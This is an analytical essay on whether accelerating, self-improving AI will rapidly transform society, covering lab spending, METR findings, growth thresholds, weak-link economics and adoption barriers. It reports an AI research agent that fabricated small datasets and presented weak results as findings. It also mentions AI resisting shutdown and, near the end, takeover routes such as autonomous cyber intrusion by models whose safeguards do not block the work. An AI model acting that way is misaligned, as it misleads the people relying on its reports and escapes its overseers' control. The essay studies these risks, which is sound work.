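OpenAI has published figures on how much its researchers use AI. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart of the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents. This spending was close to zero in February 2026, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise began in late July because staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

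This spending and the hundredfold growth in the share of research compute that OpenAI's coding agents use leave no doubt that its researchers rely on AI. But spending doesn't measure how much they get done. A researcher who spends $600 a day may be getting four times as much done as one who spends $150, or may be running a more expensive model on the same problems.

For xAI there is only a prediction. According to the Los Angeles Times, Musk said in March that the company might fully automate the improvement of its models by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a figure comparable to Anthropic's, and METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so it is hard to tell whether the whole industry has sped up or one company has caught up after a slow couple of years.

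### What nobody has measured

None of these figures tests for self-sustaining acceleration, because nobody held the outside inputs fixed. METR ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, but compute was still growing.

Progress can double in speed even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. Below the threshold of 1, feedback multiplies the effect of outside inputs such as chips and staff. In the simplest version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, the long-run growth rate is proportional to 1 / (1 − s), where s is the total strength of the loops. If s rises from 0.4 to 0.7, growth eventually becomes twice as fast, provided that outside inputs keep growing at the same rate. If the company then stopped buying chips and hiring people, progress would slow down. An acceleration of 1.9 times could therefore come from a loop well below the threshold or from one above it.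 Finding out which would require measuring how fast Anthropic's models improve on a fixed supply of chips, and no company is likely to run that experiment voluntarily.

The figures also don't separate coming up with ideas from carrying them out. Claude can lead a task that a person thought of, and a faster experiment can test a person's hypothesis. If most of the important ideas still come from people, the supply of good ideas could become the next bottleneck, and nobody could predict that from either the 26 per cent or the 80 per cent figure.

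METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to train models on. METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to work that is broader or harder to specify, such as most work in hospitals and courts.

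## What counts as a transformed society

In 2018, the White House described AI as quickly transforming American life and business. It didn't specify how much had to change, so the claim was hard to refute. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) contrasts statements like this with the work of researchers who use the same word for change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

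### As large as the industrial revolution

The larger meaning comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who came across this definition underestimated how large a change it described. To show the scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

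Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of several ways. One is to be capable of doing the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, at about the cost of employing people. An AI could meet this condition on the day its developers finished it, before anyone had lost a job. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly defines transformative AI by what it can do, and adds that it would fully automate human labour "if implemented". So "transformative AI" can mean AI that has transformed society or AI that could, but a society counts as transformed only once the change has happened.

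Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that such a change has to be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, however motivated and well resourced. These changes differ in how much of life they affect and how extreme they are. Nuclear weapons permanently changed warfare but not farming or schools. Electricity changed nearly everything, though less radically than the industrial revolution did. By these criteria, AI could transform policing or war and leave the rest of society much as it was.

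### Growth thresholds and doubling times

Economists usually define a transformed society by its rate of economic growth. Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) defines the "Singularity" as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) sets the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30 per cent a year for world output. Ajeya Cotra used "transformative AI" to mean AI that drives world growth to about 20 to 30 per cent a year. That definition makes it easy to confuse the technology with its effect, since no AI could qualify until growth had reached that rate.

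These rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. If output grows by a fraction g every year, it doubles in

ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 23 years | Roughly the world economy today |
| 19 per cent | 4 years | The slower doubling in Christiano's test |
| 20 per cent | 3.8 years | Nordhaus's Singularity |
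| 30 per cent | 2.6 years | Davidson's explosive growth |
| 100 per cent | 1 year | The faster doubling in Christiano's test |

Some economists have imagined much faster growth. Cunningham's collection of definitions includes Robin Hanson's suggestion that the world economy might come to double in anywhere from a week to a month. Even at one doubling a month, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

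World economic growth has never come close to 30 per cent a year. Output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Over a longer period, though, growth has sped up. Davidson notes that annual world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent, but only a few hundred more to reach 3 per cent. He considers both explosive growth and stagnation plausible this century.

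The industrial revolution would fail these tests because they measure speed and it was slow. A future transformation could fail them too. If world output grew by 6 per cent a year for fifty years, it would be 18 times as large, compared with about 4 times at 3 per cent. Most people would call that a transformed world, even though growth would have stayed far below Nordhaus's threshold.

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for how sudden "takeoff" is, meaning the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. "Slow" is misleading, because output would still grow by an average of 19 per cent a year for four years.

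Daniel Kokotajlo checked historical estimates for a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, meaning a doubling that took less than a quarter of the time of any earlier doubling. He found only two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, a period with sparse data. The industrial revolution wasn't one of them, so a society can change completely without a fast takeoff.

The test can also make steady progress in AI look like a sudden jump. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI produces 1 unit of output and the rest of the economy 1,000. AI's part grows fivefold every year, and the rest grows by 3 per cent. After four years, total output has risen by only 75 per cent. In the fifth year it more than doubles. AI's output grew at the same rate throughout but was at first too small to affect the total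 much, so this would count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test.

### What output leaves out

Economic growth is only one of the nine challenges for economists that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal list in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*. The others include income distribution, decision-making power, safety and human well-being. Official output figures also measure AI's contribution poorly, because they leave out much of the value of free digital services.

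A survey of economists shows how far output and other measures can diverge. According to Forecasting Research's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14 per cent chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reproduces their forecasts for the American economy in this scenario. Growth would rise from 2.4 per cent in 2025 to only 3.5 per cent in 2050, a rate at which output doubles every 20 years. But the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one would fall from 62.6 to 55 per cent, and the richest tenth's share of wealth would rise from 71 to 80 per cent. The economists attributed about half of the fall in labour force participation to AI. They were more uncertain about this scenario than about any other.

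For **employment**, the participation rate is therefore a better sign than output. The unemployment rate is less useful because it leaves out people who have given up looking for work, and in the same forecasts it rises only from 4 to 6 per cent. Another sign is the share of national income that goes to workers. In Nordhaus's simulation of a Singularity, growth passes 20 per cent at about the time the owners of capital receive 80 per cent of all income. A workers' share that small would mean that most income no longer depended on anyone's work, though workers wouldn't necessarily be poorer, since wages in the simulation also rise very quickly.

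This would put pressure on **institutions**, many of which are designed for a society in which people earn wages and make the decisions. Governments that rely on taxing wages would need other sources of revenue, so one sign of transformation would be a fall in the share of tax revenue that comes from labour. Another would be a law that lets AI agents sign contracts or own property. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek) describes one chapter of that conference volume as arguing that contract law and market oversight would need fundamental redesign if AI agents traded with one another.

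The **distribution of power** is harder to measure. Wealth is part of it, but a company or government could gain a great deal of power without a matching rise in wealth. Another chapter in the same volume argues that AI could make central planning more efficient than markets. If so, it would matter a great deal who controlled the AI. A reasonable sign is the share of the world's AI computing power held by the few largest owners, together with whether courts and legislatures can still make those owners change course.

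**Human control over AI** could weaken in two ways. An AI system might resist its operators, and the clearest sign would be that it kept running, or kept control of money or computers, after they had tried to shut it down. People might also come to depend on AI so heavily that they couldn't turn it off without serious harm, even if the AI never resisted. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that trying to eliminate electricity now would probably cause catastrophic loss of life. You could test whether a hospital had become this dependent on AI by asking whether it had recently worked for a day without it.

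**Daily life** can be measured with surveys of how people spend their time. In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that technology would leave people wondering how to fill their leisure. Nordhaus observes that people still show no sign of having all the goods or leisure they want. If most people's paid work fell to an hour or two a day, time-use surveys would show the change even if output stayed almost the same.

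Some of these signs could appear without the others. A country might lose control of its AI while nearly everyone still had a job, or automate most jobs while its elections and courts carried on as before. When someone predicts that AI will transform society, it helps to know which of these they expect to change, and by how much.

### Fast or slow AI, fast or slow society

If rapid AI progress and rapid social change were the same thing, two of the four cells in this table would be impossible.

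| | Society changes slowly | Society changes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **AI improves slowly** | Models level off, and most firms find few profitable uses for them | Models stop improving, but today's models spread through the economy |
| **AI improves fast** | Better models arrive every few months, but most work outside AI companies stays much the same | AI automates research, then other sciences and most jobs |

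The top left cell resembles a 2024 forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and equipment) by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. That is less than 0.07 per cent a year, too little for most people to notice. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) points out that the estimate doesn't allow for models better than those of its time.

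The top right cell is one of three futures in Anthropic's June 2026 essay. Favaro and Clark imagine that AI progress stalls, perhaps because larger models stop bringing much benefit, or because the world can't supply enough chips and electricity. Existing models would still bring major changes in this future, without any further self-improvement. As a sign of this, Favaro and Clark cite a project called Glasswing, in which Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and fixing them quickly enough became harder than finding them. They also write that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000.

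They consider a stall unlikely, and Glasswing is evidence about software security, not the whole economy. But the general point doesn't depend on Anthropic's claims. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argued in 2019, when AI was far weaker, that wider use of existing surveillance technology could permanently change policing and state power.

Acemoglu's estimate and Favaro and Clark's scenario both assume that AI capabilities stay fixed, but they fall in different columns, partly because Acemoglu was writing about much less capable models. The rest of the difference depends on how many firms reorganise around AI, and how well they do it. *The AI Transformation Gap Index* notes that an economy-wide average includes firms that never adopt AI and firms that try and fail, so the leading firms could gain far more than the average. A few companies might do the work of 1,000 people with 100 while national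 productivity hardly changed, so society would change fast only if such companies became common.

The bottom left cell has a good precedent in ordinary computing. Nordhaus calculates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014. American productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and was much slower after 1970. Computers changed office work and communication a great deal over those decades, but overall economic growth did not speed up with them. Nordhaus's explanation is that an economy also needs labour, energy and materials, and that phones cannot produce food.

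AI may be following the same pattern so far. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that AI has quickly saturated one benchmark after another, while its economic effects have been disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. Some of the research it cites is from 2025 and can't show what effects the latest models are having. The economists' forecasts for rapid AI progress would also belong in this cell if output were the only measure, but they are closer to the cell on the right when judged by employment or wealth.

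In the bottom right cell, everything speeds up together. Favaro and Clark expect that an AI able to automate its own development would have skills that transfer to other sciences, and that capable robots might soon follow. Davidson describes how growth could then reinforce itself, as new ideas raise output, some of the extra output pays for more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas.

The definitions allow for all four cases. An AI that designed its own successor in a sealed data centre, and did nothing else, would meet Favaro and Clark's definition of recursive self-improvement without changing any farm or school. A cheap new source of energy that pushed world growth above 30 per cent would meet Davidson's definition of explosive growth without any AI. Neither definition implies the other, so anyone who expects self-improving AI to transform society needs an argument for how it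 would do so.

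## Does faster AI progress bring rapid social change?

People who expect self-improving AI to transform society soon usually rely on an argument like this one, whether or not they spell it out:

1. AI progress accelerates.
2. The gains are broad, and reach well beyond the tasks that a laboratory can score.
3. People and firms soon get the improved systems and put them to use.
4. The tasks left to people, machinery or the law don't hold back output.

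Therefore, society changes fast.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. Someone who gave each of the last three an 80 per cent chance, and thought they were independent, should give all three together only about a 51 per cent chance. But they are connected. An AI with broad skills would be easier to put to use and would leave less work for people to do, so evidence for premise 2 is also some evidence for premises 3 and 4.

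Even if a premise is false, society could still change rapidly by another route, possibly one that doesn't require wide adoption.

Premise 1 is uncertain, but suppose that it's true and that leading models keep improving faster and faster.

### Could AI get better at research and little else?

An AI that speeds up AI research doesn't have to be good at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capability, which is skill at finding better algorithms and feeds back into research, from broad capability, which is skill at the work that produces economic output. In this version of their model, broad capability doesn't feed back into anything, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration doesn't depend on it. A company could meet the condition without its models getting any better at other work, such as running a hotel.

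How well broad capability keeps up with algorithmic efficiency depends on the pass-through, the term used here for the percentage rise in broad capability when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. In the earlier example, the feedback loops added up to 1.1, so efficiency grew at an ever faster rate. Suppose that every 1 per cent rise in efficiency also lowers the pass-through by 0.2 per cent. After a tenfold rise, AI researchers would see efficiency growing 26 per cent faster than at the start. But the pass-through would have fallen by 37 per cent, so most employers would see broad capability growing about 21 per cent more slowly.

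Cunningham and colleagues think the pass-through could fall because good data on practical work is scarce, whereas computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. They admit that this division is too simple. A narrow acceleration would probably extend to much of mathematics and programming, because those tasks are also easy to check. That would have real but very uneven economic effects.

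Reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the results. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports Andrej Karpathy's view that this is why models have improved much more at code and mathematics than at writing or consulting. If a consultant advises a shop to change its suppliers, it may take a year to find out whether the advice was good, and even then a change in sales might have another cause, such as the weather.

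*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This division differs slightly from the one between narrow and broad capability. AI research includes open-ended tasks, such as choosing a research question, so the gap could weaken premise 1 as well as premise 2.

Their main evidence, which Salvaggio also relied on, is the experiment with unpublished NeurIPS papers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The original researchers scored one of the agent's versions 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

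The agent handled the engineering and proposed directions much like those the human researchers had taken. But it tested them on tiny datasets, some of which it had made up, and presented the weak negative results as findings. In both runs it dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach after that. It finished with more than half the model budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats.

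The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and scaffold probably doesn't explain them. Both models are now several months old.

METR found something similar when it added tasks that require judgement to its tests of public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results in November. In one task, the models had to design new ways of evaluating AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical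 arguments.

This is decent evidence of a chasm, but weaker evidence that it is growing. Showing growth would take repeated measurements of open-ended work, and the NeurIPS experiment gives only one. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it regularly with better models.

Figures from real work count less against premise 2. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate doubled from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The rate varied a lot with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. A company can test such code, so a task that is easy to check isn't necessarily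 easy for AI.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's figures, along with some from Google, to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam thinks the length of task that OpenAI's agents can reliably complete in the company's own work is growing much more slowly than benchmark trends predict. If that's right, forecasts based on benchmarks overestimate the speed of progress. Even so, OpenAI's own figures show that capability at real work is still rising quickly.

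Someone who accepts all of this can still defend premise 2 by arguing that narrow gains will lead to broad ones. For example, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI built only to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples and to keep learning while people use them. Such a model could learn a new job much as a new employee does, without a program to score every attempt. Nobody knows whether such a method is within reach. But if narrow AI found one, the gap between narrow and broad capability could close quickly and with little warning, because progress on open-ended tasks would have been slow until then.

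### Where discovery has sped up

If the gains were already broad, discoveries should be coming faster in many fields. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks for this in public records up to August 2026, treating January 2026 as the earliest month in which AI's effects might show.

The sharpest rise was in software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers use to break into computers. The developers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 in the whole of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the number went from 6 to 39 by early August. The more serious kinds of flaw generally rose less. So did flaws that attackers are known to have used. One security company that METR quotes counted 45 per cent more known vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the six months before, but only 10 per cent more exploited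 ones. (Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw years after its discovery, so that gap may not last.)

Mathematics also appeared to have sped up, though METR had trouble measuring it. The number of new papers in combinatorics nearly doubled between January and July, but not every paper contains a discovery. AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists. This part of the note was out of date by November, when, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #196*, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859 and appears on several of the lists METR had checked.

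METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation. It tracked seven measures, including the time needed to train a small language model, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the speed of a commercial program for planning problems. AI had contributed to a few of the records, but the trends looked much the same as before. Stockfish, for example, was still gaining about 50 rating points a year, as it had since 2013.

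METR calls this a puzzle. A program can score all of these problems, and recursive self-improvement depends most on better algorithms. One possible explanation is that people have paid for a great deal of AI time to look for vulnerabilities. Another is secrecy, because AI companies have good reason to hide any method that makes training cheaper. If secrecy explains it, premise 1 is unaffected and the public record is a poor guide. If the problems are harder for AI, the gains are even narrower than they look. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

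There was also little sign by the summer that AI had changed what a typical scientific paper contains. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that papers on the preprint server arXiv didn't contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. The number of papers had grown fastest in AI itself, where more and more of them were about language models. Output per author had risen since late 2022, but mostly because papers had more authors.

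Premise 2 is therefore mostly false in 2026. AI is transforming the search for software flaws and has solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, but neither directly changes how a school or a building site works. Cunningham and colleagues predicted in September that AI would solve long-standing mathematical puzzles while messier fields moved slowly. It is much harder to say whether the premise will still be false in two years.

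### Getting AI into use

Even if the improved models are good at nearly everything, people still have to pay for them, allow their use and learn to work with them. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krier argues that people who predict an overnight transformation overlook these steps, and are really describing an entire economy that improves itself without any physical or human constraints.

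Krier starts with cost. Investors will cover an AI company's losses for a while, but they eventually expect revenue, much of which must come from customers who find the models useful. Krier quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explaining that the company can't buy a trillion dollars' worth of compute a year for 2027 because it would go bankrupt if demand arrived even one year later than expected. Premise 1 therefore partly depends on premise 3, since slow adoption would slow AI progress by leaving developers with less to spend on chips.

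Regulation, lawsuits, compliance rules and political opposition can also slow change. Political opposition has already affected the supply of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

**Adoption** is slow even where nobody objects. Firms have to connect a new system to old ones and find out what it does badly, and their staff have to change how they work. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years.

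That is less than half a per cent a year, far too little to meet any of the growth thresholds for a transformed economy. The executives expected productivity to rise more than output, so they seem to have been planning for slightly fewer workers. The survey came out before the strongest models now on sale, and executives may not notice the AI that their staff use unofficially. But it covers firms in general, whereas most of the dramatic figures come from companies that make AI.

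One of Krier's examples involves no human customers. In it, someone tells an AI system to invent and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The agent running the research decides that it needs a hundred times more compute and pays a second agent to build a data centre. The second agent pays a third to mine the silicon, copper and steel, and the third pays a fourth to build a fusion reactor to power the mining equipment. Trillions of dollars change hands, 99.9 per cent of it between AI agents, and no person has to buy a product or get used to a new one.

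Krier accepts that an economy like this could grow extremely fast. But it exists to carry out a human wish, and its agents eventually have to deal with the human world. The mine needs land and permits, and the reactor needs a connection to the power grid. The cure has to work in human bodies, which respond at their own speed, and people have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Krier concludes that growth would depend on how fast AI can build and verify things under those conditions.

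This example is hard to use as an argument against rapid social change, because the agents would have built mines, data centres and a fusion reactor by the time the cure reached its first trial. World output could have passed Davidson's 30 per cent threshold before any patient had recovered. Krier himself thinks AI may well bring very high economic growth, and doubts only that the wider economy will grow at an ever-increasing rate within this decade.

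Krier's example also assumes, as he openly states, that the agents follow instructions. An AI that ignored its instructions might also ignore planning law, and then permits wouldn't slow it down. Someone like Lermen, who expects people to lose control by default, would reject this assumption.

The usual reply to Krier is that capable AI will find ways around the obstacles. If approval for a new drug takes too long, AI can design one so well that it needs fewer trials, simulate the trials, or help the regulator read the application in an afternoon. If old firms are slow to adopt AI, new firms that use it from the start can take their customers. Kapoor and colleagues say that many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's harshest critics, believe something like this.

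Krier answers with the example of the Indian drug industry in the 1990s. Its companies bypassed the Western way of developing drugs by inventing far cheaper manufacturing methods, but they still needed years of trial and error, negotiation with regulators and reorganisation to change the industry. Krier argues that bypassing a bottleneck is itself a kind of deployment, and so it takes time.

The Indian companies had only human researchers, though, and AI might do the thinking in that work in weeks. It couldn't do the same for the time spent waiting for other people. How much AI could speed up the process therefore depends on how much of those years was spent thinking and how much waiting, and Krier doesn't say.

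Kapoor and colleagues take a position in between. They agree that clinical trials would hold up AI-designed drugs, but argue that trials take years partly for reasons people could change. Reducing the delay would require someone to work out which trials a computer simulation could replace and persuade a regulator to accept the simulation. On this view, the speed of adoption is partly a political choice, and a forecast that treats it as fixed, whether fast or slow, will probably be wrong.

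### Weak links

Even if everyone adopts AI wherever it can do the work, some tasks will still be left to people and machines. Premise 4 requires that these tasks don't hold back the rest. The economist Charles Jones, whose equation for research came up earlier, doubts this. In a 2026 paper with Christopher Tonetti, he calls such tasks "weak links" because they limit output as the weakest link limits a chain.

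Suppose each patient at a clinic needs a scan, a nurse and a bed, and that each day the clinic can read 100 scans but has nurses for 40 patients and beds for 30. It can treat 30 patients a day, and an AI that reads a million scans a day would not change that. Doubling the number of beds would raise the total only to 40, because the clinic would then have too few nurses to treat more.

Most of the economy is less rigid than this, because people can often make do with less of one thing if they have more of another. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily they can. In the clinic it is zero. Suppose that AI takes over 20 per cent of the economy's tasks and does s times as much of each, while the other 80 per cent stay as they were. If the elasticity is one half, total output rises by a factor of

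1 / (0.8 + 0.2/s),

which is the same formula as Amdahl's law. If the elasticity is 1, output rises by a factor of s^0.2. The difference hardly matters at first and later becomes enormous:

| How much more AI does of its tasks | Total output if the elasticity is one half | Total output if the elasticity is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.22 times | 1.58 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.25 times | 3.98 times |
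| 1,000,000 times | 1.25 times | 15.8 times |

In the middle column, output can never rise by more than a quarter, however good the AI gets. (If the people who used to do the automated tasks moved to the remaining ones, the limit would be about 56 per cent.)

This is because things get cheaper as they become abundant, and if the elasticity is one half, their price falls faster than their quantity rises. AI's tasks start out with 20 per cent of all spending. Once AI does a thousand times as much of them, their share falls to about 0.025 per cent, and making them even more abundant adds almost nothing to output. Nearly all spending goes on what remains scarce, such as the nurses and the beds. If the elasticity is 1, AI's tasks keep their 20 per cent share however abundant they become.

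Software is a good place to look for weak links, because AI now does so much of the programming. Suppose a company's programmers use AI to write 2.8 times as much code. If writing code used to make up about 36 per cent of the work behind a release, and nothing else got faster, the company could produce only 1.3 times as many releases.

The rest of the work is deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what users complain about. The extra releases might not get many users either, because people have limited time to try new software and AI doesn't give them more.

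### When growth would become explosive

The limit set by weak links rises as AI takes over more tasks. If AI took over 95 per cent of tasks instead of 20 per cent, the limit in the middle column would be 20 times today's output. At 99 per cent, it would be 100 times. So the argument depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks, as well as how good it becomes at those it already does.

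In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model this process. An ordinary economy invests some of each year's output in more machines. Each extra machine adds less output than the last, because the number of workers doesn't grow as fast as the number of machines. But if AI can do part of the workers' job, the economy can also invest in more AI workers. These produce more goods, improve AI's algorithms and design better chips, which raises output again. Growth becomes explosive when each dollar spent on running AI ultimately brings back more than a dollar of output.

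Whether growth becomes explosive in their model depends on three things: the share of income that now goes to workers, how quickly research runs into diminishing returns, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector. Using published estimates for the first two, they calculate that growth would become explosive if AI took over only 13 per cent of tasks in every sector. At 8 per cent, the economy's long-run growth rate would double.

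Automating research on computer hardware does by far the most to bring on explosive growth. Automating a task there, such as part of chip design, has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods, such as serving customers in shops. This is because hardware research has suffered much less from diminishing returns than other research.

The 13 per cent threshold applies to the whole economy, so it isn't enough that AI already writes most of the code at some companies. AI would also have to take over 13 per cent of the tasks in farming, construction and every other sector, or a good deal more in research to make up for doing less elsewhere. Passing the threshold also wouldn't cause immediate upheaval. Davidson and colleagues note that in an economy only just above it, runaway growth in output could take many decades to develop.

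In their fastest example, AI does all of the research on software and a small fraction of the work everywhere else, and output reaches infinity within six years. No real economy could do that, but growth would be far above anything on record well before the six years were up.

Both results assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, as in the last column of the table, which rules out weak links from the start. Davidson and colleagues say so themselves. They think bottlenecks are an important part of the economics of AI, and they accept Jones and Tonetti's point that with an elasticity below 1, growth from a fixed set of automated tasks would trail off. Their answer is that AI could keep taking over new tasks fast enough to make up for this. They present their conclusion as a statement about what is possible. (One of the four, Anton Korinek, now works at Anthropic's research institute, though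 he did this research at the University of Virginia.)

Jones and Davidson's group disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both sides accept that scarce human tasks would slow growth, and both could accept that growth would take off if AI removed those tasks quickly enough. They need a measurement of how quickly AI is removing these tasks across the whole economy, not only in programming. If AI mostly improves at things it already does, as it would under a narrow acceleration, the weak links would keep limiting growth. Someone who already believes premise 2 will therefore find premise 4 much easier to believe.

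### Forecasters who were asked both questions

For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", who have exceptional records at predicting events of all kinds. The forecasters estimated how likely AI progress was to accelerate, and how likely certain extreme events would be if it did.

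For acceleration, METR asked how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast. This meant that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

The experts' median answer was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. When the groups assumed that AI had turned out to be better than human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5 and 18 per cent. Good results on scored, day-long research tasks wouldn't have changed their answers much, partly because many of them already expected such results by 2027. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' view that open-ended work is the better test.

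The experts and superforecasters hardly agreed at all on the consequences for society. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. For each event, the experts' median estimate was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Both groups raised their estimates considerably when told to assume that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but the gap between them remained.

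The sample of eighteen people is very small, and the experts weren't representative of AI researchers. The forecasts also date from August 2025, before most of the evidence now available on AI research. Energy use is a crude measure of social transformation, since half of all office workers could lose their jobs without world energy consumption doubling.

Most of the experts took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do nearly anything a person can, and expected that to change energy use massively. They therefore inferred premise 2 from premise 1. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether the acceleration implied artificial general intelligence. But they doubted that even artificial general intelligence would change energy use so much, because they expected physical and technical barriers, and people, to get in the way.

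## Could AI change society without being widely adopted?

Slow adoption and weak links limit how fast AI can change society through ordinary business. But a single company or state could use a very capable AI in ways that affect people who have never used it.

The strongest case for linking self-improvement to social change is that AI might change society without being widely adopted. Suppose one company's AI speeds up research so much that the company gets years ahead of everyone else, but the company releases nothing for other firms to adopt. It might still change society if its AI can break into other people's computers, give one army a decisive advantage or run its own factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several such dangers separately, including takeover by AI, takeover by whoever controls superintelligence (AI far better than people at every intellectual task)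 and destructive new weapons.

### What each route would take

Cyber operations have the fewest requirements. An AI that could break into well-defended networks without help would need no equipment beyond computers to run on and a connection to its target. The operator would also need a model whose safeguards don't block the work, and would have to finish before the victim's security staff react. One operation might take hours or days, and many copies of the AI could work at once.

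A single discovery made with AI could affect many people who don't use AI themselves. Banks and governments protect their data with encryption systems, and CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that America's National Security Agency called discoveries by leading AI companies, alongside possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to such systems. If somebody found a practical way to break a common form of encryption, a single user could exploit it, and the harm would grow the longer everyone else took to replace their encryption.

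A military advantage takes more than software. An AI that analysed intelligence and planned operations better than a rival's staff could help an army soon after its commanders came to trust it, and only that army would have to adopt it. New weapons would take longer because, even if an AI designed one in a week, people would still have to test it, produce it in large numbers and learn to use it, which usually takes years. A rival with nuclear missiles could also retaliate in the meantime.

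A state could start a war over an AI that hadn't yet done anything, if it believed a rival was about to gain a decisive lead. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* describes the imminent development of superintelligence as an existential threat to the power of everyone who isn't developing it. It discusses a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who expect states to sabotage any rival AI project that seems close to dominance. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM.

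Robot factories have the most requirements. An AI would have to design robots that can do most physical work, then direct the mining, construction and assembly needed to make more of them. It would need land, power and raw materials, and people would have to do much of the early building. The robots would also have to learn how to do the work. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, raises the possibility that enough data on human perception could train robots to do all physical labour, but that AI researchers couldn't automate the collection of that data.

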